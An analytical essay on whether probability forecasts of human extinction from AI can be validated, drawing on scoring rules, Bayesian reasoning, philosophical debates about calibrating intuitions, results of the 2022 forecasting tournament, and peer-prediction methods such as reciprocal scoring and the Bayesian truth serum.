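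Of the 108,000 questions, only about 1,100 concern events with a true probability below 1%. The others do not affect the result, so assessors who could pick out the rare events in advance would need only those 1,100. This number is rough because it assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve, but only five or six of the 1,100 events would be expected to happen, and the result would depend heavily on which ones did.

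A larger error is easier to catch. Suppose G gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. If she were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events of this kind happens would be only about 5%. Given the true probability, it is almost certain that none will happen. So a few hundred questions could provide good evidence against her. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong for rare events in general, although it is fair when assessors look only at overall scores on a mixture of ordinary questions.

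The conclusion about extinction can survive this correction. To collect 1,100 rare events, or even 300, assessors would need questions such as whether a particular bridge will collapse this month. Many of these would resolve quickly, and a forecaster who did well on them would have shown that she can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one in familiar settings. But that skill may not carry over to extinction, just as an election forecaster's skill may not carry over to questions about aliens. Questions about AI disasters would be more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and they may not be independent, since a single unexpected advance could cause many of the disasters together.

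Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules may push estimates upwards. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can never recover, while one who says 1% instead of one in a million loses almost nothing on each question. They infer that an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the high end of her range. More precisely, they say in a note, she maximizes her expected score by stating the mean of the probabilities she considers possible, which may be well above the median.

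The gap between her median and her mean can be large. If she thinks the true risk lies between one in a million and 1%, and considers each tenfold step equally likely, her median is 0.01% but her mean is about 0.11%. It is less clear that this gap makes her estimate inflated. An official who wants to know how much harm to expect on average needs the mean, because the median gives no extra weight to the possibility that the risk is near 1%.

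### How much survival would show

Forecasts of extinction itself can be checked against at most one outcome. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI experts in a forecasting tournament held in late 2022 gave a median probability of 3% to extinction from AI by 2100, and forecasting experts gave 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will not settle which group was right, since both considered extinction from AI unlikely.

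A forecaster who says 3% gives survival a probability of 0.97, and one who says 0.38% gives it 0.9962. Survival therefore favours the second forecaster over the first by a ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should end up about 50.7% confident in the lower figure, a negligible shift that takes three-quarters of a century to obtain. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent cases of this kind, all ending in survival.

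Extinction would be much better evidence, favouring 3% over 0.38% by nearly 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it.

Each year of survival adds some evidence, but the yearly contributions up to 2100 multiply to the same 1.03. If both groups spread their risk evenly over the years, a single year of survival favours the lower figure by a ratio of less than 1.0004. A forecaster who put most of a 3% total risk in the next decade would give us evidence sooner, but the total amount of evidence would be no greater.

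Survival past the forecast date can be strong evidence against extreme forecasts of extinction. It would favour a forecast of 3% over one of 99% by a ratio of 97 to 1, so anyone who is nearly certain of extinction by a definite date is making a testable claim. It would favour 3% over 30% by a ratio of only about 1.4, which would move someone who started out undecided between those two forecasts to about 58% confidence in the 3% forecast. For most of the range in which informed people disagree, survival would leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

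### The case for publishing the numbers anyway

People who run forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, could accept all this and still defend putting probabilities on extinction. One reason is that numbers are clearer than words, so someone who states 0.38% can't later claim to have meant something else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

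This is a good reason to prefer numbers to vague words, but it doesn't show that the numbers are any good. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a guess written as 0.38% looks more authoritative than the same guess in words. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. People may still interpret an exact number differently.

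Accountability is a more promising defence. A forecaster who answers shorter-run questions about AI puts her reputation at risk. If the pace of progress keeps surprising her, we have some reason to distrust her views on the long-run danger, whether she dismisses it or insists on it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They think that skill at predicting when AI will reach various milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task, because milestones are neither unique nor rare.

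Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead about what the milestones mean. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Question writers have to make questions narrow so that the outcomes can be scored, and a narrow question may leave out most of what made the original one interesting. Likewise, the hypothetical forecaster's benchmark record can show that she predicts scores accurately without showing that she understands what the scores imply.

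Short-run questions are most useful when forecasters also say how the answers would change their long-run forecasts. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid before 2035. She would put the probability of extinction at 6% if the attack happened and 1% if it didn't, so her overall estimate is 3%. A rival whose overall estimate is 0.38% thinks the attack has only a 5% chance of happening, and would put extinction at 4% if it happened and about 0.19% if it didn't.

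If the attack happens, the evidence favours the forecaster's view of such attacks by 8 to 1, far more than survival until 2100 could favour either of them. Their estimates of extinction would then be 6% and 4%, so most of their original disagreement was about something that people could check by 2035. The attack would not show whether 6% or 4% is closer to what the evidence supports, or whether both are far too high.

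## Extending a partial track record to questions that never resolve

By 2035 the forecaster and her rival will know whether an AI-assisted attack has shut down a power grid, but neither will ever see an outcome that settles whether the risk of extinction was 3%. Anyone who relies on her extinction forecast is using her record on checkable questions as evidence of her reliability on this one. Philosophers have argued about when this is legitimate, mostly when discussing their own intuitions about imagined cases such as the stopped clock.

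### Cummins's dilemma

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether his telescope had created them. According to *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (Irikefe, 2024), the philosopher Robert Cummins said in 1998 that the proper response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape and colour were already known and see what distortions it introduced. To calibrate a source, such as an instrument or a faculty, is to check it against answers obtained independently of it.

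Cummins argued that nobody can do the same for philosophical intuitions. The test answers would have to cover the same subject as the intuitions and come from a source that did not itself need checking, which rules out intuition. They also could not be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees, since a test that everyone is bound to pass is pointless. He thought that only a fully worked-out theory could supply such answers. But someone with a complete theory of knowledge could apply it to the man with the stopped clock and would not need her intuition about him. Cummins concluded that intuition deserves no trust until it has been checked, and that checking it requires a theory that makes it unnecessary.

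The dilemma seems to fit an extinction forecast exactly. To check the forecaster's answer directly, we would have to know whether humanity goes extinct by 2100, and if we knew that, we would not need to ask her.

However, perception would also fail Cummins's standard. In Irikefe's example, an eye specialist tests a patient with a letter chart. The specialist knows which letters are on the chart only because somebody has looked at it. If that person's eyes need testing too, someone else must look, and the chain must end with eyes that nobody has tested. Sosa made a similar reply in 2007. Cummins was also less strict about the telescope, since people know the sizes and colours of things on earth mainly by looking at them.

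This reply counts against the claim that an uncertified source deserves no trust at all, but it gives the forecaster less support, because perception has an advantage that she lacks. Avner Baz, another critic of philosophers' intuitions, points out that people who misperceive things tend to bump into them, while a philosopher with an odd intuition only finds that her colleagues disagree. Irikefe answers that feedback from reality doesn't guarantee good judgment. In one survey of almost 700 American adults, 15% of Donald Trump's voters said that a half-empty photo of his inauguration showed more people than a photo of Barack Obama's crowded one, compared with only 3% of non-voters. But most of Trump's voters did not make the mistake, so the survey hardly shows that looking at the photos was useless. A forecaster of extinction may be just as invested in her view, and she can't observe the outcome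 she is predicting.

### Why a source cannot certify itself

A forecaster cannot legitimately use her judgment to test that same judgment, even if people may use eyesight to test eyesight. Jonathan Vogel illustrates the problem with Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge and counts each reading as another success for it.

Vogel used the example in 2000 as an argument against reliabilism. Suppose the gauge is reliable. According to a simple reliabilist, Roxanne knows that the tank is full whenever the gauge leads her to believe it. She also knows, by looking, that the gauge reads "full". She can deduce from this that the gauge is right this time, and after enough repetitions infer that it is right in general. Each step seems to meet the reliabilist's standard, yet she plainly can't learn that a gauge works by reading it over and over. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen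 argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before knowing that it is reliable.

Her procedure fails because it would have produced the same result if the gauge had been stuck. Checking the tank with a dipstick would be a real test because the two readings could differ. Nobody has to certify the dipstick first, as long as it isn't wrong whenever the gauge is.

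This also explains why the eye test works. If the patient misreads a letter, the specialist probably won't misread it in the same way. Brian Weatherson made the related point that sight, touch and hearing can check one another, whereas intuitions don't seem to divide into kinds that could do this. Irikefe objects that the other senses are no more certified than sight. That is true, but the objection fails if a good check requires separate errors rather than prior certification.

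Asking colleagues is a better test of the forecaster's 3% estimate than thinking it over again, but only to the extent that they could have reached a different answer. If they all learned about AI risk from the same few essays, their agreement adds little, because an error in those essays could have misled them all. A historical comparison, an economic model and a survey of engineers would be more independent of one another. If all three pointed to similar risks, this would be some evidence for that level of risk, provided nobody had adjusted them until they agreed.

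### A tested part and a theory of the instrument

We can sometimes check a source on part of its domain and use a theory of how it works to extend the result to the rest. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) call this extrapolative calibration. It requires a partial certified basis, which is a set of cases whose answers we have independently, and a theory of the instrument, which explains how the source tracks its subject. Cummins assumed that the test answers must cover the whole subject, but here they cover only part of it, so we can still learn something new from the source after checking it.

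Galileo's telescope needed both a track record and a theory of how it worked. People checked it against towers and other objects on earth, but they couldn't check it against craters on the moon. One of his opponents, Martin Horky, could therefore accept that it worked on earth and still deny that it worked on the sky. A good theory of lenses would have answered him where looking at more towers would not, because it explains why light from the moon passes through the glass in the same way as light from a tower.

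A theory of this kind can also describe a human skill. Ichikawa (2011), in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology*, discusses professional baseball outfielders, who know at once which way to run for a catch but mostly can't explain how they know. According to research he cites, a fielder runs so that the ball seems to her to follow a straight line. If this is right, we can say something about catches that nobody has seen her attempt, including where her skill stops, which we could not learn from her record of catches alone. She should cope with a ball hit unusually high, because she can still keep its apparent path straight, but not with one that disappears into the lights.

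Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers don't yet have a good way to extend a partial track record for their intuitions to questions that never resolve, though they might in the future. We have some independent grounds for trusting everyday intuitions, but no theory that supports extending this trust to the strange cases philosophers discuss. The theory available for experts would extend to strange cases, but nobody has certified the experts' intuitions to begin with.

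Irikefe replies that there is a suitable theory, on which people judge philosophical cases with the same capacities they use for everyday ones. He limits the claim to "mundane" cases, which could easily occur given how the world is now. Winning a lottery is mundane, although very improbable, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Swampman, a philosopher's example of a perfect human duplicate that forms by accident, is not mundane. Irikefe compares people judging mundane cases to chess players who can understand a new move because the board and pieces have not changed.

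He also thinks that experiments should overrule the theory where the two conflict. One of his examples is a study in 23 countries and 17 languages, in which between about 70% and 90% of people agreed that a character in a Gettier-style story lacks knowledge. This is good evidence that the intuition isn't peculiar to one culture, but weaker evidence that it is correct, since an error that everyone shares would also produce agreement.

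A defender of the forecaster could similarly argue that she weighs evidence about extinction with the same capacity she uses for benchmarks. She probably does, but Galileo also pointed the same telescope at towers and at the moon, and Horky questioned whether the new target affected its reliability. Irikefe's restriction to mundane cases keeps the targets similar. Extinction from AI might not require any new physics, but it could well involve agents more capable than people, which would make it less similar to the benchmark questions.

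### Why asteroids are different

Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of extinction from AI, accept such an estimate for asteroids. Scientists can use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They then extend this relationship to much larger impacts, estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, and combine the two results.

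Suppose, with invented figures, that impacts releasing at least one unit of energy happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times as rare. Impacts of at least a million units would then happen about once in a million years. If each tenfold increase made them only eight times as rare, they would happen about once in 262,000 years. An error of a fifth in this factor, compounded over six tenfold increases, therefore changes the answer by a factor of nearly four. Data on thousands of small impacts can keep the error in the factor small, but they can't show that the same relationship holds for impacts a million times as powerful. That assumption needs support from physics, which applies to large asteroids as well as small ones, and from other evidence such as old craters.

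People have also recorded many small accidents involving AI, but it is unclear what a curve extended from these to extinction would measure. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice is not a small version of an AI system that takes control of a country, in the way that a pebble from space is a small version of an asteroid. Companies also change their systems in response to accidents, whereas publishing the frequency of asteroid impacts does not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to model AI progress by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. They consider such assumptions much weaker than those about asteroids, and point out that the assumptions don't address whether people would lose control of such a system.

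The asteroid estimate also doesn't depend on any scientist's personal record, because another competent person using the same data and physics would get a similar answer. If there were an equally good theory of how advanced AI affects society, an official could use it and would have much less need to know who was a good forecaster. Without one, she has to ask whether success on the AI questions that people can check is evidence of reliability on the ones they can't.

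### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on the relevant dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-run questions. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophes up to 2100 and forecast many nearer events. The organizers planned to compare participants' short-run accuracy with their accuracy on questions resolving in 2030 and 2050. They also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

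The Forecasting Research Institute published its first study of the results in September 2025. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The clearest surprise in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is how fast AI improved. The table gives the average probabilities that the 169 participants had assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

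| Observed AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect one underlying surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. In that case they count more like a single result, which would favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. In the same tournament, AI experts also gave a higher probability of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, but the results support the experts' view of AI progress, not yet their view of whether that progress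 will kill everyone.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, as they had with AI. Perhaps people who specialize in a technology tend to be optimistic about how quickly it will advance. This would have made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate without either group having better insight into its field.

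Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. All of them did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

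The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes the participants' performance less disappointing, but it also limits what we can learn from their records, since a no-change rule would predict survival however great the danger. If a forecaster only matches the rule, her score gives us no more reason to trust her forecasts than the rule's, though her reasoning might.

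The institute also divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero leaves open

A score on 38 questions depends heavily on luck. Suppose the true probability of every event is 50%. One forecaster always says 50%, while another says 40% or 60% at random. The first is better, but the second will get the better Brier score about 31% of the time with 38 questions and about 14% of the time with 100. If a hundred people forecast like the second in a 100-question tournament, about 14 of them should finish ahead of one who always says 50%.

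*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulations to argue that 100 questions are not enough to show reliably who is more accurate in the long run. A longer record can still reveal skill. Superforecasters in an earlier project stayed accurate over hundreds of questions and more than one year, which would be hard to explain by luck. Scores on 38 questions from one tournament are much weaker evidence of skill.

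Luck in the scores also hides any relationship between accuracy and other things. The reliability of a score, as statisticians use the word, is the share of the variation between people that comes from lasting differences between them. When two measurements are noisy and their errors are unrelated, the correlation we should expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

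Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about long-run risk is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the institute measured the beliefs perfectly. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. A study with 169 participants would produce a statistically significant result only about 57% of the time.

The beliefs are noisy too. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even if the beliefs had a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation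 would fall to about 0.14.

The null result is still informative despite the noise. If the observed correlation among 169 people was exactly zero, the ordinary 95% margin of error would be about 0.15 in either direction. Assuming the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.3, correcting for its noise widens the margin to about 0.28. On these assumptions, a strong link between accuracy and either optimism or pessimism about the long run is unlikely, but a true correlation of 0.2 in either direction would fit the result well.

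A zero correlation could also appear even if skill extended perfectly to long-run questions. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% risk of extinction, and the best forecasters all say 1%, while half of the worst say 0.01% and the other half say 10%. Accuracy would then have little or no correlation with how high someone's estimate was, even though the accurate forecasters would be the ones to trust. To notice this, we would have to check whether the accurate forecasters' estimates were closer together, as well as whether their median was higher. Even if their estimates were closer together, they might share a mistake.

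The tournament questions may be another reason for the null result. A commenter on the institute's announcement quoted its finding that people most and least worried about AI risk agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two groups expect nearly the same events over the next few years, those events can't show much about which group is right about 2100. Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear catastrophes. Some of them may know a lot about all three, but it is at least as plausible that a general outlook on how fragile the world is influences all their estimates, and benchmark results would hardly test that outlook.

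### Errors in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey, open from November 20 to December 20, 2025, that asked the panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% was five. The 2026 forecast was still much too low, but only by about three problems.

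The panel's forecasts were closer on another question a few months later. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took experts about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was still below both medians, but more than seven months remained in which a model could exceed them.

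These results fit an earlier pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023 and found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. If forecasts are always too low by a similar amount, an official could correct for the error, just as one could for Cleo's timid rain forecasts.

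But some forecasts of AI progress have been too high. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had on the whole been slower than predicted. An official who adjusted every forecast of AI progress upward would therefore have made this one worse. To correct forecasts reliably, she would have to know which forecasters tend to be too low, and on what kinds of question.

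Long-run forecasts are even harder to correct. In 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, while superforecasters expected 2047. The definition required AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts underestimated programming scores, but the panel's record doesn't show why. If they generally underestimate how fast AI improves, the date should probably be earlier. If the reason is that AI is unusually easy to train on problems whose answers a computer can check, the error is much weaker evidence about other occupations.

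The AI Futures Project connects the short run to the long run more explicitly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says the group's original model used METR's measurements to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep for programming than its human software engineers. By the time of that update, the group's timelines had become slightly shorter, and it said its modelling had improved. Whether or not the model is right, it has the form that extrapolative calibration requires, because it starts from something measurable and states the assumptions that connect it to something that can't be measured yet. Critics can dispute those assumptions without judging the forecasters' talent.

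### How much a good record should change an official's mind

Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the hypothetical forecaster is competent to judge extinction, in whatever sense the official's decision requires. The forecaster has an excellent record on AI benchmarks. The official thinks that someone with the long-run competence would have a record this good with probability 0.8, and that someone who follows AI closely but lacks the competence would have one with probability 0.6. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability is

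(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 ÷ 0.64 = 0.25.

So the excellent record raises the official's confidence from 20% to 25%. A figure as high as 0.6 is plausible because, if simple rules can match individual forecasters, many people without any insight into extinction should be able to build good records on AI benchmarks.

A bad record would have changed the official's confidence more than a good one. On the same assumptions, someone with the long-run competence would have a bad record with probability 0.2, and someone without it with probability 0.4, so a bad record would lower the official's confidence from 20% to about 11%. It makes sense to lose some confidence in a person who keeps misjudging benchmarks, even if success on them would not have raised it much.

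The official would probably be wrong to treat each of five good years as separate evidence of the same strength, which would raise her confidence in the forecaster's long-run competence from 20% to about 51%. Suppose 80% of people with that competence are skilled at benchmarks, and so are 60% of those without it. Once the official is certain that the forecaster is skilled at benchmarks, her confidence in the long-run competence is 25%. Further benchmark successes can't raise it, because a longer record doesn't make benchmark skill any better as evidence of long-run competence.

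To justify a larger increase in confidence, the official needs a reason to think that people without the long-run competence would rarely succeed as this forecaster has. She could find one in a theory of how the forecaster reaches her answers. If the official could lower her estimate of the probability of such success without the competence from 0.6 to 0.1, the same success would raise her confidence that the forecaster has it from 20% to about 67%.

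### What a theory of the forecaster would explain

The theory of the outfielder describes what she does as she runs, and it implies that she will fail if she can't see the ball. A useful theory of the forecaster would likewise identify her method and the conditions under which it fails, but saying that she has good judgment identifies neither.

Perhaps she only extends recent trends. Her benchmark record would fit this explanation, since trends in AI scores have often continued. If it is right, we should expect her to be wrong when a trend breaks, and we have no reason to trust her about extinction, which would not continue any trend she has observed. The tournament's results make this explanation plausible for many successful forecasters.

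Or she might understand what produces the trends. She may know which methods of training AI are close to their limits, how companies decide what to build next and how governments react when something goes wrong. Her forecasts would succeed either way while the trends continue, so ordinary benchmark questions don't distinguish the two possibilities well. The official should look for cases where they would lead to different forecasts. Suppose scores on a benchmark have risen steadily for three years, but the forecaster predicts that they will level off because companies have nearly run out of a certain kind of training data. If scores do level off for that reason, this is stronger evidence that she understands the causes than many correct predictions that scores would keep rising. Several such cases would make it much less likely that she was only extending a line.

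The official could also find out how quickly the forecaster's accuracy declines as questions become less ordinary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats the extension to long-run questions as an unsolved problem. The 2022 tournament will provide further evidence in 2030. One of its questions for that year is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of about 1%, and experts gave it 9%. The forecast covers only eight years rather than eighty, but it is much closer to the questions people care about than a forecast of next year's benchmark score.

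AI forecasting systems may help map the decline because they can answer far more questions than a person can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their success falls off on other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a future event would probably change if another happened first. Long-run forecasts about AI rely on many judgments of this kind, such as the forecaster's 6% probability of extinction if the attack on a power grid happens.

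A curve of declining accuracy would still stop at the last kind of question people can check. To extend it further, the official would need a reason to think the decline continues smoothly, as physics gives scientists a reason to extend the curve for asteroids. If the forecaster succeeds because she understands how executives and officials make decisions, her accuracy might fall gradually while people are still in charge, then collapse once AI systems make most of the important decisions. A theory that predicted this would not support her 3%. It would give the official good reason to consult her about how a government will respond to the next accident, but also good reason not to treat her as an authority on what happens after people lose control.

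## Signs of competence that do not need outcomes

An official who has no theory of how a forecaster reaches her answers can still check for signs of competence today. These include whether the forecaster predicts her colleagues' answers well, whether her probabilities are consistent with one another, whether she gives the same answer when shown the same case twice, and whether other experts respect her. Researchers have proposed measures for most of these signs, and some have experimental support, but an astrologer who followed a strict rulebook might do well on all of them.

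### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will ever settle. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding them for predicting one another's forecasts. An organizer recruits people with strong track records, divides them into groups that don't communicate, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be careful and accurate, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

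She might also expect them to be lazy. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build serious models and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy solutions by assuming that everyone knows at least one participant will work hard, and that people who work hard expect others who do so to reach the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for extinction from AI, since participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after thinking about it for months.

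The test of the method used questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group knew that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, and a second knew that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, a random draw decided the prizes. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than the random draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding a match with the panel.

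The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring motivates people to forecast well, but the official wants to know whether a person with a high reciprocal score is a good forecaster. The panel in the experiment was also considerably more accurate than the people trying to match it, with a median score of −0.87. Matching a panel helps only if the panel is accurate, and nobody can check that for forecasts about extinction.

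Their second study includes a case of skilled people agreeing and being wrong. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without various policies. The teams ranked the policies' effects in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of total deaths was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, whereas the official counts were nearly 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Good forecasters with an incentive to match one another can therefore all miss in the same direction, though this doesn't prove that their ranking of the policies was wrong.

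Reciprocal scoring can also penalize the person the official hopes to find. If one forecaster notices a flaw in an argument that everyone else accepts, she earns nothing by acting on it unless she expects the others to notice it too. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works well for articles, which people can find by searching, but all 50 people may miss a flaw in a shared assumption for the same reason.

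### The low estimates of good peer predictors

In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast long-run risks and separately predicted what experts and superforecasters would say. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the median AI forecasts of all participants with those of the 20% who predicted others best. In the table, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

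| Group | Extinction by 2100, everyone | Extinction by 2100, best peer predictors | Catastrophe by 2100, everyone | Catastrophe by 2100, best peer predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

The difference is large, especially among the experts, though their best fifth was only five people. If skill at predicting others is a sign of skill at judging extinction, the official should move towards the lower figures.

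Superforecasters were better than experts overall at predicting other people's forecasts, but Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come from knowing one another's views rather than from skill at forecasting.

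People also tend to assume that others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This could produce the pattern in the table whatever the true risk is. Suppose one person thinks the risk of extinction is 5%, another thinks it is 0.001%, and each expects superforecasters to agree with her. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the first misses it by 4.62 percentage points and the second by 0.379. If the organizers penalize squared distance, as in the COVID-19 study, the first person's penalty is about 150 times as large. She would look like a poor judge even if the evidence supported 5%.

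If predicting others well were a good substitute for accuracy, we would also expect the most accurate participants to give lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's short-run scores are noisy, but so far they show no link between accuracy and lower risk estimates.

Repeating the tournament may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published medians now give future participants an obvious number to aim at. Forecasts could converge on 0.38% or 3% because participants all know the others have seen those figures. The official would then see agreement grow even though no one had learned anything about AI.

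*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using this kind of measure alongside accuracy and extending it to judgments of which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. This seems more promising for choosing what to investigate than for choosing whom to believe. A forecaster who can predict what her opponents would find persuasive has at least understood their arguments.

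### A truth serum for opinions

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a related method that doesn't need a panel of proven forecasters. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. She gets a bonus if her own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and loses points if her prediction was inaccurate. The bonus is

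ln(actual share who gave her answer ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.

Suppose 100 researchers say whether the evidence supports a risk of extinction from AI above 1%. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 40% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.4^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or about 26%. The actual share is 40%, so everyone who said yes gets a bonus of ln(0.40/0.264), or about 0.42. For no, the actual share is 60% and the predicted share is about 71%, so everyone who said no gets −0.17. In the simplest version of the scoring, those who said no also lose about 0.10 because they predicted 20% for yes when the actual share was 40%.

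The method encourages honesty because people usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. So people who believe the risk is above 1% expect more agreement with that view than people who reject it do. They therefore expect their honest answer to be the one most likely to earn a bonus. Prelec's proof assumes, among other things, a large group of people who would have the same expectations if they had the same information. Karger and colleagues cite a later study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

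An honest opinion can still be false. Prelec later worked with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy on finding the truth by looking for the answer that is more common than people predicted. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes. The method finds the correct answer here because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong, which makes "no" more common than the group predicted.

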